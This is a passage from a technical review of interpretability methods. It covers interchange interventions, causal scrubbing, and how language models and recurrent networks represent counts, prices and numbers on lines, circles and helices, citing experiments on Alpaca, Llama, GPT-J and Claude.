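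In one of their examples, a program rounds numbers down to the nearest ten before adding them. For 17 + 25, it adds 10 and 20 to get 30. The true sum, 42, rounds down to 40, so the program is off by 10. This happens whenever the final digits add up to 10 or more, as they do for 45 of the 100 possible pairs, so the average error is 4.5. An earlier definition by Beckers and colleagues uses the largest error instead of the average. With a cutoff of 5, this program would pass under the average but fail under Beckers and colleagues' definition, because its largest error is 10.

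The cutoff for an approximate match has to come from the purpose of the explanation. An error of 0.3 may not matter in an estimate of someone's age, but it could change the answer if a later layer compares the value with a threshold.

### How a yes-or-no answer hides errors

Suppose a network takes two numbers, x and y, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and outputs whether x + y is greater than 1. One of its components stores x exactly. The analyst's program divides the range from 0 to 1 into n equal bins and represents x only by the midpoint of its bin. With two bins, it treats both 0.1 and 0.4 as 0.25.

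The analyst copies x from a source input, where its value is x′, into a base input with its own y. After the swap, the network answers "yes" if x′ + y is greater than 1. The program answers "yes" if m + y is greater than 1, where m is the midpoint of the bin containing x′. They disagree only when y lies between 1 − x′ and 1 − m. Since y is uniform, the probability of this is the distance between x′ and m. Each bin has a width of 1/n, so this distance is spread evenly between 0 and 1/(2n) and averages 1/(4n). Therefore

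IIA = 1 − 1/(4n).

If the network outputs the sum itself, the program's error is m − x′. This error is spread evenly over an interval of width 1/n centred on zero, so

mean squared error = 1/(12n²).

| Bins | IIA for the yes-or-no answer | Mean squared error for the sum | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.083 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 87.5% | 0.021 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 97.5% | 0.00083 | 0.03 |

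With one bin, the program always uses 0.5 for x, yet it matches the network on three-quarters of the swaps. Its value for x is almost always wrong, but the error changes the answer only if it moves the sum across 1. If the network output the sum and the analyst required exact equality, IIA would be 0% for all three programs.

She could count only the swaps that should change the program's answer, as Geiger and colleagues did in 2021. The one-bin program never predicts a change, so it would have no tests to pass, which would expose it as an empty hypothesis. The other programs would be little affected. The one with two bins would still score 87.5%, and the one with ten would score 96.6%.

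A tolerance on the sum is more informative, but the result depends heavily on how large the tolerance is. With ten bins, every value is within 0.05 of its bin's midpoint, so all swaps pass at a tolerance of 0.05, but only 20% pass at 0.01.

Bins also violate the abstract invariance condition. When y is 0.7, the network answers "no" if x is 0.1 and "yes" if x is 0.4, although both values are in the lower of two bins. Instead of using the midpoint, a program in the style of a projected abstraction would predict a 40% chance of "yes" for that bin, because two-fifths of the bin lies above 0.3. The analyst could compare this prediction with the share of "yes" answers over many swaps. It assumes that x is spread evenly within the bin, so the program could match the network on one dataset and fail on another where most values are near 0.5.

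### Resampling the remainder

Bins give causal scrubbing inputs to draw from, because it can replace x with any other value in the same bin. With n bins of width 1/n, two random points in a bin are 1/(3n) apart on average, so the scrubbed network gives its original answer with probability 1 − 1/(3n). This probability is 66.7% for one bin and 96.7% for ten.

In its appendix on causal scrubbing, Redwood Research describes a method that doesn't require bins. The analyst proposes a function φ that predicts the component's activation from the input, and writes

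activation = φ(input) + residual.

The two terms add up to the original activation, so splitting it this way leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The hypothesis is that only the prediction carries important information. To test it, the analyst keeps φ for the base input and replaces the residual with that of another, randomly chosen input.

Suppose a component appears to encode temperature, and the analyst predicts its activation as twice the temperature plus 1. For an input at 20 degrees, the prediction is 41. If the real activation is 41.2, the residual is 0.2. Scrubbing replaces this residual with the residual from a random second input, which does not need to have the same temperature. If the second input is at 5 degrees and has a residual of −0.1, the scrubbed activation is 41 − 0.1 = 40.9.

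If the residuals are only noise, moving them between inputs should leave the average loss about the same. But suppose the component responds more steeply above 30 degrees and later layers use this steeper response. The straight-line prediction misses the change in slope, so the residual contains information about high temperatures, and moving it to the wrong input will increase the loss. Redwood Research recommends this method especially for hypotheses about numerical quantities.

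In the x + y example, predicting the midpoint of the bin leaves a residual equal to the position of x within the bin. Resampling the residual produces a random point in the same bin, so the score is the same as before. Predicting x itself leaves no residual, so the hypothesis passes perfectly, as it should.

A perfect score proves little if φ is too flexible, because a table listing the activation for every input would also leave no residual, whatever the component does. Redwood Research acknowledges that such rewrites are always possible and says that causal scrubbing checks whether an explanation is faithful, not whether it is enlightening.

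The analyst could also remove the residual by setting it to zero. In the example, this would be the same as using the midpoint and would raise agreement to 1 − 1/(4n). Redwood Research generally prefers resampling because a fixed replacement can produce activations that the network never normally has, with unpredictable effects. For instance, if a replacement happened to increase a model's numerical answers, the model would seem to get worse on data where it already guesses too high and better on data where it guesses too low. Resampling a residual reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, since adding one input's residual to another's prediction may also give an activation that no input produces.

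Redwood Research reports results as the percentage of loss recovered, where 100% means the scrubbed network does as well as the original and 0% means it does no better than when the correct answers are shuffled. Redwood warns that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction". In the x + y example, for instance, scrubbing with ten bins recovers 93.3% of the loss if we count wrong yes-or-no answers, but 99.5% if we use the squared error of the sum. With one bin, the figures are 33% and 50%. The hypothesis about x is the same under both losses, so percentages based on different losses are not comparable.

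### How Alpaca judges a price

Wu and colleagues compared programs with true-or-false variables to programs with continuous ones in an experiment on Alpaca. The prompt told Alpaca to answer "yes" only if a price fell between two bounds. All amounts were between $0.00 and $9.99, and the bounds were $2.50 to $7.50 apart because Alpaca made errors with narrower and wider ranges. Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly.

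The first of the four candidate programs has a variable for whether the price is above the lower bound, and the second has one such variable for each bound. The third computes the midpoint of the range and checks whether the price is within half the range's width of that midpoint. The fourth stores the range and compares the price with it at the end. All four solve the task perfectly, but they do not all predict the same answer after a swap.

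Suppose the base question is whether $1.00 is between $2.00 and $6.00, and the source question is whether $5.00 is between $3.00 and $8.00. The table shows each program's prediction after a swap, followed by the experimental results.

| Program | Value copied from the source | Predicted answer | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the lower bound | price is above the lower bound | yes | about 0.50 | 0.90 |
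| Check both bounds | price is above the lower bound | yes | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Distance from the midpoint | midpoint is $5.50 | no | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Identity of the range | range is $3.00 to $8.00 | no | about 0.60 | 0.72 |

In the third program, the base price is $4.50 from the new midpoint, but half the base range's width is only $2.00, so the answer is "no".

The two programs that check bounds matched Alpaca about as well as Alpaca's accuracy allows, although IIA can be higher than accuracy if a swap corrects a mistake. The other two did better than a random rotation, but by less than half the gap between that baseline and Alpaca's accuracy. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the bounds.

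The search covered seven of the 32 layers, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt, and the results are from the best of three training runs. The checks appeared at about layer 10, shortly after the price, and later at the final token. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5–10% of the dimensions.

The match also held when the questions changed. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation for the first program using only the range from $5.49 to $8.49, then tested it on the range from $2.51 to $5.51. IIA was 0.95, as high as Alpaca's accuracy on that range. For the program that checks both bounds, IIA was 0.83 both when irrelevant text preceded the question and when the answers were "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". It was 0.88 on questions that Alpaca answered correctly and 0.71 on those Alpaca got wrong, so Alpaca may use much the same process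 even when it makes a mistake.

These checks matter because Boundless DAS can find an apparent match by chance. In a randomly initialised model of the same size, it reached an IIA of up to 0.69, compared with 0.66 for always giving the most common answer. The match fell to zero in every test with changed questions.

The evidence against the range program is weaker than it appears in the table, because the search covered only the price and the tokens after it. Alpaca could store the two bounds at the earlier tokens where it reads them and look them up when it reaches the price.

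It is also unclear whether Alpaca stores a true-or-false value. It might instead store the price minus the lower bound, which is −$1.00 in the base above and $2.00 in the source. Copying $2.00 would change the answer to "yes", just as copying "true" would, so the answer alone can't distinguish the two, as in the x + y example. Researchers could compare sources in which the price is barely above the bound with sources in which it is several dollars above. If Alpaca assigns a higher probability to "yes" as the margin grows, the variable is probably continuous.

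### Numbers in counting networks

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that the match can be graded even for a count, whose whole-number values should make exact matching easier. Their networks read between one and 20 "demonstration" tokens and a trigger token, then had to produce the same number of response tokens, followed by an end token. The training data never labelled the numbers, and it left out the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 so that the researchers could test the networks on them.

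The networks studied were GRUs and LSTMs, two kinds of recurrent network that read one token at a time and carry all their information forward in a hidden state. The demonstration and response tokens were different in one version of the task and the same in another. All the networks analysed were at least 99% accurate.

There are two obvious programs. The up-down program keeps a single count that rises with each demonstration token and falls with each response, and a variable that records the current phase. The up-up program counts demonstration tokens and responses separately and stops when the totals are equal.

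Grant and colleagues tested the up-down program by swapping its count between sequences. Suppose the base sequence has had one demonstration token, the trigger and one response, so its count is 0 and the network should end it. The source sequence has had three demonstration tokens, so its count is 3. After the swap, the network should produce three more responses and then the end token. They considered the swap successful only if every later response token and the end token were correct.

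The search used either DAS or an invertible linear map. Unlike the rotation in DAS, the linear map does not have to keep the variables' directions perpendicular. The table gives the IIA for the up-down program's count and for the up-up program's count of demonstrations.

| Network and task | Up-down count, rotation | Demonstration count, rotation | Up-down count, linear map | Demonstration count, linear map |
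|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, different tokens | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| GRU, same token | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| LSTM, different tokens | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, same token | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

When the tokens were different, rotations fitted the up-down program clearly better than the other program. Linear maps fitted both well, so they were much less useful for deciding between them. Grant and colleagues suggest that this may be because the up-down count is the difference between the other program's two counts. Linear maps fitted a third program less well. This program moves along a fixed interval in steps whose size depends on the total, and it reached only 0.72 and 0.89 in the GRUs for the two tasks.

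That third program came from examining a GRU trained with the same token in both phases. Its hidden state moved along a line during the demonstration, then jumped to the start of a parallel line and moved in the same direction again, at a speed that depended on the total. Neither counting program describes this well. The researchers therefore concluded from the 0.99 only that a linear map can recover a count from this GRU's state and use it to control the output, not that the GRU has a count variable in the same sense as the others.

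Rotated directions worked much better than individual neurons. In an LSTM with 20 neurons per vector, two neurons rose and fell closely with the count, but swapping both gave an IIA of only 0.40. The errors had no consistent pattern, such as being off by one.

### Larger numbers and larger errors

In a GRU with 128 dimensions, the accuracy of swaps declined fairly smoothly with larger counts and with larger differences between the base and source counts. Similarly, people find large numbers harder to compare than small ones. Grant and colleagues call variables like the GRU's "graded" or "symbol-like".

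A linear map of a small LSTM shows how a count can be both discrete and imprecise. The hidden state moved along the one direction assigned to the count in nearly equal steps, one for each demonstration token, and then stepped back towards zero during the response. (Other networks store numbers on circles or helices instead of lines.) The steps were regular enough to label with whole numbers, as some methods for extracting programs from networks do. But the trigger token added an extra step that the first response undid, and during the response the direction for the phase also changed somewhat with the count. Swapping this one-dimensional count succeeded 83% of the time.

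The decline at larger counts may come only partly from how the GRU represents numbers. Every training sequence passes through a count of 1, but only about one in 16 reaches 20, so the network is trained much less on large counts. The rotation was also trained on more examples with small counts. Grant and colleagues mention both imbalances but did not test their effects. Training another rotation on equal numbers of small and large counts would show how much of the decline comes from how the rotation was trained.

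The scoring may add to the effect, because higher counts require more correct tokens. After a swap that leaves two responses to produce, the network must get three tokens right, including the end token. With 18 left, it must get 19 right. If each token independently had a 99% chance of being correct, the success rates would be 97% and 83%, even if the network stored both counts equally well. Recording how far each output is from the required length would help distinguish a slightly wrong count from a complete failure.

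Wider networks generally had higher IIA, although narrower ones could also solve the task. Grant and colleagues speculate that extra dimensions make it more likely that the subspaces for different variables are perpendicular.

### Transformers recalculate the count

A recurrent network has to carry a count forward because, unlike a transformer, it can't look at earlier tokens again. Grant and colleagues found that two-layer transformers recalculate the count at each step. The program that fits them assigns 1 to each demonstration token and −1 to each response token, then adds the values. After three demonstration tokens and one response token, for example, the sum is 2, so two responses remain.

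Swapping a running count in these transformers gave an IIA of only 0.11 to 0.13. Swapping the value of a single token gave 0.88 in transformers without position information and 0.80 in those with it, which could partly solve the task from a token's position. Adding filler tokens that did not count towards the total made position less reliable, and IIA rose to 0.94.

In another test, they replaced a response token's entire first-layer output with one from a different sequence. If the transformer passed its count from token to token, it should then have continued from the wrong number. It kept to the original sequence in 96% of tests, so later tokens were not relying on a count stored in that output. The replaced token could still have held a count for its own prediction.

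Grant and colleagues also prove that a transformer's number of layers limits how many times it can update a count by carrying it from one token to the next. Attention can pass an updated count to the next token only once per layer, so a chain of 15 updates needs at least 15 layers. These networks appear to avoid the limit by adding up all the earlier tokens in one layer, a method the proof doesn't cover.

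The researchers tested this directly on a simplified task, using a one-layer transformer with no position information. Attention takes a weighted average of contributions from each earlier token. Adding another response token's contribution should make the network stop one step earlier, and adding another demonstration token's contribution should make it stop one step later. Both changes moved the stopping point as predicted every time.

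## Continuous quantities encoded on circles, helices and other curves

Language models often store a single number across several dimensions, so that the activation traces a curve as the number grows. Copying only one of those dimensions from another input's activation can produce a value that neither input had.

A circle is less simple than a straight line, but it keeps values farther apart when activations must stay within a limited range. If ten digits are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, neighboring digits are only 0.22 apart, compared with 0.62 around a circle of radius 1. Middle values are also hard to detect on a line, because a weighted sum of the coordinates is always largest at one end. On a circle, each digit has some weighted sum that is larger for it than for the other nine.

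*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about counts from 1 to N. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would wastefully take N dimensions, but a single dimension would not keep the counts distinct enough. A curve that bends through a few dimensions is a compromise.

### Swapping one coordinate of a circle

A circle can represent the digit a by the point

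(cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10)).

Each digit is 36 degrees further around the circle than the last, and later layers can read the digit from the angle. For example, if the base input holds 0 and the source input holds 3, their digits are at (1, 0) and (−0.31, 0.95), respectively.

| Coordinates copied from the source | Result | Angle | Nearest digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1, 0) | 0° | 0 |
| First only | (−0.31, 0) | 180° | 5 |
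| Second only | (1, 0.95) | 44° | 1 |
| Both | (−0.31, 0.95) | 108° | 3 |

Copying only the first coordinate gives a 5, which appears in neither input. An analyst who expected a 3 might wrongly conclude that the component doesn't hold the digit.

Rotating the coordinates doesn't remove the problem. A swap along the line that joins 0 and 3 would work for those two digits, because their points differ only in that direction. It would also work for 1 and 2, 4 and 9, 5 and 8, and 6 and 7, whose connecting lines are parallel to it, but it would not be exact for the other 40 pairs. Swapping any digit for any other therefore takes two dimensions, although a one-dimensional subspace could look correct on a poorly chosen set of examples.

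### Weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into independent parts, as with latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together. A circle does not split in either way. On a unit circle, the coordinates are dependent because if the first is 1, the second must be 0.

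Using approximate versions of these tests, they ranked 1,000 clusters of SAE latents from GPT-2. The clusters in which weekdays, months and years of the 20th century formed circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. But a circle in the activations doesn't show that the model computes with it. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", and 10 of 144 similar questions about months.

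Two larger models did better. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. To test whether these models use their circles, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the first five principal components of the weekday token's activation to a circle. They then calculated another weekday's point on the circle from the formula, moved the activation to that point, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average.

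In early layers, this intervention on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector, and usually more than swapping the five principal components. The circle therefore carries enough information to determine which day or month the model starts from. But setting the rest of the vector to its average also removes any other copy of the weekday, which an ordinary interchange intervention would leave in place. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the circle would still determine the answer if such a copy remained.

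Engels and colleagues also moved Mistral's activation to points inside and outside the circle, trying 21 radii and 100 angles. Mistral's answers suggested that the model uses the angle to determine the weekday.

### Numbers on a helix

A circle with a period of 10 can't distinguish 7 from 17. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that language models combine several circles with a straight line:

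helix(a) = C B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

The list B(a) has nine entries, and the matrix C, which they fitted by regression, turns them into an activation vector. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the part with period 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. The linear term and the circle with period 100 give the number's rough size. (For whole numbers the sine with period 2 is always 0, so eight entries do all the work.)

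They tested the formula mainly on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters that solves 80.5% of additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. They gave it a problem with the wrong first number, a′ + b, and replaced the activation at a′ with the helix's prediction for a. They then measured how much this raised the model's score for the correct answer to a + b. For comparison, they also tested a polynomial, which also had nine terms, and the first nine principal components of the real activation. The table gives the largest increase in any layer.

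| Task | Whole vector | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

On addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the whole vector. Its flexibility alone can't explain this, because the polynomial has as many terms and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. On multiplication, the helix has only 66% of the whole vector's effect and does worse than the principal components, so the activations must contain useful information that the formula leaves out.

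Numbers represented on a circle can be added by adding their angles. With a period of 10, the digit 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Their sum is 432 degrees, or 72 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J does this for every period. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers to the last token, multilayer perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 combine them, and later layers read the answer. In some layers, a helix for a + b predicted the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did, as measured by the effect on the answer.

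Other models may depend less on these circles. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) used DAS to find the subspace that carries the answer to arithmetic problems, then kept the 11 directions that best matched periodic functions. It reported that intervening on those directions alone produced 84% of the full intervention's effect in Llama-3.1 8B but only 23% in Gemma4-12B-it, a newer model that also handles images.

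### Adding months as ordinary numbers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* found that Llama-3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. The weekday and month circles suggest a different method, in which the model turns August half-way round a circle of 12.

DAS located the starting month and the answer at the final token. Swapping the starting month just before the multilayer perceptron in layer 18 worked almost every time. Just after it, the success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer began to work almost perfectly. So the model combines the starting month and the number of months to add in layer 18. But a probe for the circle of months did not reliably find it at the final token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

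They then moved the answer's subspace from month questions into ordinary addition problems. The subspace from "six months after August" made Llama answer 14. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although the answer to both is March. A circle with a period of 12 would have put both sums at the same point. These swaps produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. The reverse swap, from addition into questions about months, weekdays or hours, produced the expected answer at least 40% of the time.

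The swaps also revealed why Llama makes some mistakes. When it wrongly answered questions such as "twenty months after October", the intermediate sum was still correct in 63% of interventions. In those cases the error came from converting the sum back to a month.

These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed the circle at the month's token. Changing August to September there would change the answer whether the model then rotated the circle or converted the month to a number. Their intervention therefore shows that the circle identifies the month, but not that the model adds by rotating it.

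### Counting characters in a line

Predicting where lines break in text with a maximum line width requires a count of the characters since the last break. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps this count. They used prose they had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

The average activations for each character count from 1 to 150 traced a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe still predicted the count very well (R² = 0.985), so a good linear fit doesn't show that the model stores the count along one direction. Even separate probes for each count had a typical error of five characters, so the activations for nearby counts overlap somewhat.

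To test the curve, the researchers used a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and whose next word, "aluminum", would not fit. They subtracted the average activation for the original character count and added the average for another count, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Making this edit only in the six dimensions, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, was enough to change whether Claude broke the line. Removing the six dimensions strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

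Claude also compares the character count with the line width, which it stores on a similar curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that they match when a certain number of characters remain. Several heads do this for different numbers of remaining characters, and together they estimate the distance to the end of the line more precisely than one head could.

### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

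An SAE's latents have fixed directions, so a single latent can't follow a curve. SAEs tend to use many latents instead, each active over a short stretch of the curve, because this lowers the sparsity penalty. On the digit circle, for example, four latents pointing right, up, left and down could rebuild all ten digits. The digit 3 would activate two of them, at strengths of 0.31 and 0.95, and the average sparsity penalty over the ten digits would be 1.26λ. An SAE with one latent per digit would rebuild the digits just as well, with only one latent active at a time and a penalty of λ.

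*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports the same incentive on an artificial circle, where adding latents slightly reduced the loss. The paper warns that an SAE might use latents this way rather than for rarer features.

Now suppose an analyst treats the ten latents as ten variables. The base holds 0, the source holds 3, and she copies the latent for 3 into the base. The latent for 0 is still active, so the SAE adds their directions:

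(1, 0) + (−0.31, 0.95) = (0.69, 0.95).

This point has an angle of 54 degrees, halfway between the angles for 1 and 2. To get a 3, she also has to switch off the latent for 0, so she has to swap the whole group. The ten latents therefore represent one variable with ten values.

Gurnee and colleagues used a method related to SAEs to find ten features for the character count in Claude. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Most counts activated two features, and the relative strengths of the two indicated positions in between, so ten features could closely reproduce the averages for all 150 counts. Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The drawback of the features is that they break one quantity into many small pieces.

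SAEs sometimes divide a curve less neatly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports on five types of SAE trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1 8B. These SAEs spread each curve over many overlapping and partly redundant latents, even when they reconstructed the activations well. Ideally, a few latents would span the dimensions that a curve occupies and jointly represent its whole length.

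The analyst then has to work out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions and recovered a plane containing Mistral's weekday circle. In layer 8, interventions in this SAE plane were only slightly weaker than those in a plane fitted with weekday labels. In layer 6, interventions still worked in the SAE plane but no longer worked in the fitted one. Bhalla and colleagues found that similarity of direction was a poor guide to grouping latents for colours, weekdays and temperatures in Llama. Latents at opposite ends of a curve can point in very different directions.

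Bhalla and colleagues had more success grouping latents by whether they tend to be active together or exclude each other. This also revealed a curve they had not been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They still call the grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the pattern.

An analyst who has labels can fit the curve without an SAE. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes a probe that learns both the curve and a linear map from activations to the subspace containing it. The method assumes the quantity is independent of everything else in the activation, which would not be true of attributes that vary together, such as a city's country and language.

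### Editing along the curve

The usual way to change a quantity gradually is to move the activation in a straight line from one value to another. On the digit circle, a straight path from 0 to 5 passes through the center, (0, 0), which is equally far from all ten digits, whereas a path around the circle passes through 1, 2, 3 and 4.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in layer 28 of Llama-3.1 8B. They asked the model simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and averaged the activations for each answer. They fitted a smooth curve through these averages and another curve through the model's normal output probabilities. Then they moved the activation along each path in 50 steps and measured how far the outputs strayed from the output curve.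 Lower scores in the table mean more natural outputs.

| Quantity | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the values in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight path, it often jumped between non-neighbouring values, and near the middle some unrelated words became more likely than any single weekday, month, letter or age.

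The two paths have the same endpoints, so an analyst who only wants to replace Tuesday with Friday gets the same result from either. Following the curve matters when she stops partway, for example to get a value in between.

Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a natural sequence of outputs and used optimisation to find activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24. Since the search did not start from the activation curve, this is good evidence that the curve's shape affects the outputs, though the search was confined to 32 principal components of the same activations.

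*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) shifted a language model's estimate of the mean of a bell-shaped distribution from 300 towards 700. Following a straight path made the predicted distribution much too wide by the time the mean reached 500, whereas following the curve kept its width close to the original. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tests another non-linear method and reports that it works best where the activations lie on strongly curved surfaces.

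### Are there values between the weekdays?

A fitted curve includes points between the averages, but the network might never produce activations there. Engels and colleagues found that a phrase like "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's activation towards Sunday, and one like "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

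Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea mainly on Llama-3.1 8B and concluded that the circle has seven separate states. Clock times shifted the activation in the expected direction by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring weekdays are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of a similar size.

They also edited the weekday in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving it halfway to a neighbouring day along the curve changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large edit outside the circle's plane, along the direction that separates early from late, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore has a variable for the time of day that is different from the angle of the weekday circle.

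When a sentence made the day uncertain by mentioning one as usual and another as occasional, the activation mostly moved towards the centre of the circle along one day's direction instead of stopping between the two days. In ordinary web text, the activations for each weekday were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding words shifted all seven weekdays together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, seven clusters remained.

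Wurgaft and colleagues saw smooth changes because of the layer they used. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the circle in layer 2, the output stayed almost the same near each weekday and changed rapidly between weekdays. Moving it in layer 28 changed the output more smoothly, probably because the activation there is so close to the output that small changes affect the probabilities almost directly.

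The step-like pattern shrank but did not disappear when Gupta and colleagues excluded the names of weekdays, so part of it comes from the output words. Weekdays are also an unusually strict test, because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues did not test ages, colours or character counts, so the result is no reason to expect gaps in those curves.

### One variable or several?

A curve for numbers is compatible with a causal model that has a single variable for the number, and with one that has a separate variable for each period, such as whether the number is odd (period 2), its remainder after division by 5 (period 5), and its last digit (period 10). Running the network on ordinary inputs can't distinguish these models, because the number determines all of these variables.

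Among the numbers from 0 to 99, whether a number is odd is independent of its remainder after division by 5, so the two would count as separate features under Engels and colleagues' definition of a reducible feature. But the last digit determines both and has its own circle, so the definition doesn't settle whether they are separate features.

Interventions that disturb one period and leave the others alone can distinguish the two models. If the network handles odd and even separately, disturbing that part should turn 42 into 41 or 43, but not into 44. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports a similar result. In layer 18 of Llama, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, do most of the addition. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others in that layer only reduced it to 86%. Two of the 28 respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Removing just those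 two shifted probability from the correct answer to its immediate neighbours.

The 28 neurons also fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to its own directions, which are perpendicular to those of the other groups. The evidence therefore favours the view that this model does addition using several periodic variables that together specify one number.

A less decisive experiment changed all the relevant periods at once. It used probes trained on ordinary addition to steer the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours, which shows that the tasks share these circles. But we would expect the same result if the model had a single variable for the sum. The edit also had to make the circles ten times their normal size, so other parts of the activation may carry the sum too.

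A stronger test would take the value for each period from a different source input. Suppose one source supplies "odd" from a 7, and another supplies a remainder of 4 on division by 5 from a 4. The only digit that fits both is 9, which neither source contains. If Llama uses the two remainders separately, its answer should end in 9. The analyst would also have to remove the circle for the last digit, which would otherwise still hold the base input's value.

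Claude's character count looks more like a single variable. Each of its features covers one stretch of the line of text and does not repeat at regular intervals, and moving the activation to another point on the curve changes the count as a whole. Years in Llama are harder to classify. Bhalla and colleagues found some SAE latents that were active once every ten years and others that tracked the decade, which suggests separate variables for the last digit and the decade. But they identified these latents by when they were active and did not test whether changing one would leave the other intact.

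Wurgaft and colleagues ran that kind of test on a surface that stores two quantities. They assigned a word to each square of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama long sequences of the words visited by a random walk on the grid. The activations came to form a curved sheet. Moving along the sheet in one direction changed the row that the model predicted but barely changed the column, and moving in the other direction did the reverse.

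## Non-linear maps and alignments that fit too easily

Circles and helices are curved, but each lies within a few dimensions that an analyst can swap as a group. Some networks store variables that an analyst can't separate by choosing groups of dimensions. Isolating those variables requires a non-linear alignment map, but a map that flexible may also lead the analyst to find variables that the network doesn't have.

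### Items stored by size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. Once a GRU has read the last token, its hidden state has to hold the whole sequence.

They first looked for a separate subspace for each position, using a version of DAS that also learns which rotated dimensions belong to which position. This worked only in large networks. Searching for subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens worked in medium-sized networks too. Neither search found such subspaces in networks with 48 or 64 neurons, although these networks also repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly.

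The explanation came from the gates, which control how much of each new token enters the hidden state. In a network with 1,024 neurons, different gates closed abruptly at different positions, so each position got its own neurons. In a network with 64 neurons, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token entered more weakly than the one before.

A made-up example shows how this can store a sequence. Suppose the tokens a, b and c have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the network stores the second token at a tenth of the size of the first. The sequence "a b" becomes

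(1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.1).

The network outputs a, the token whose direction best matches this state. It then receives its own output as the next input and subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0, 0.1), so the next output is b. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion representation" because the network has to peel off one layer before it can read the next.

The analyst changes the second token from b to c by adding 0.1 × (c − b), which is (−0.1, −0.1). The state becomes (0.9, 0), and the network outputs a and then c. Swapping a subspace can't make this change, because every direction in the plane depends on both tokens.

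The researchers tested the idea by learning a vector e for each token and a size s for each position j:

new state = old state + s(j) × (e_new − e_old)

s(j) = g γ^j + β j + k.

Each neuron has its own g, γ, β and k. The table shows how often each kind of intervention produced the intended sequence.

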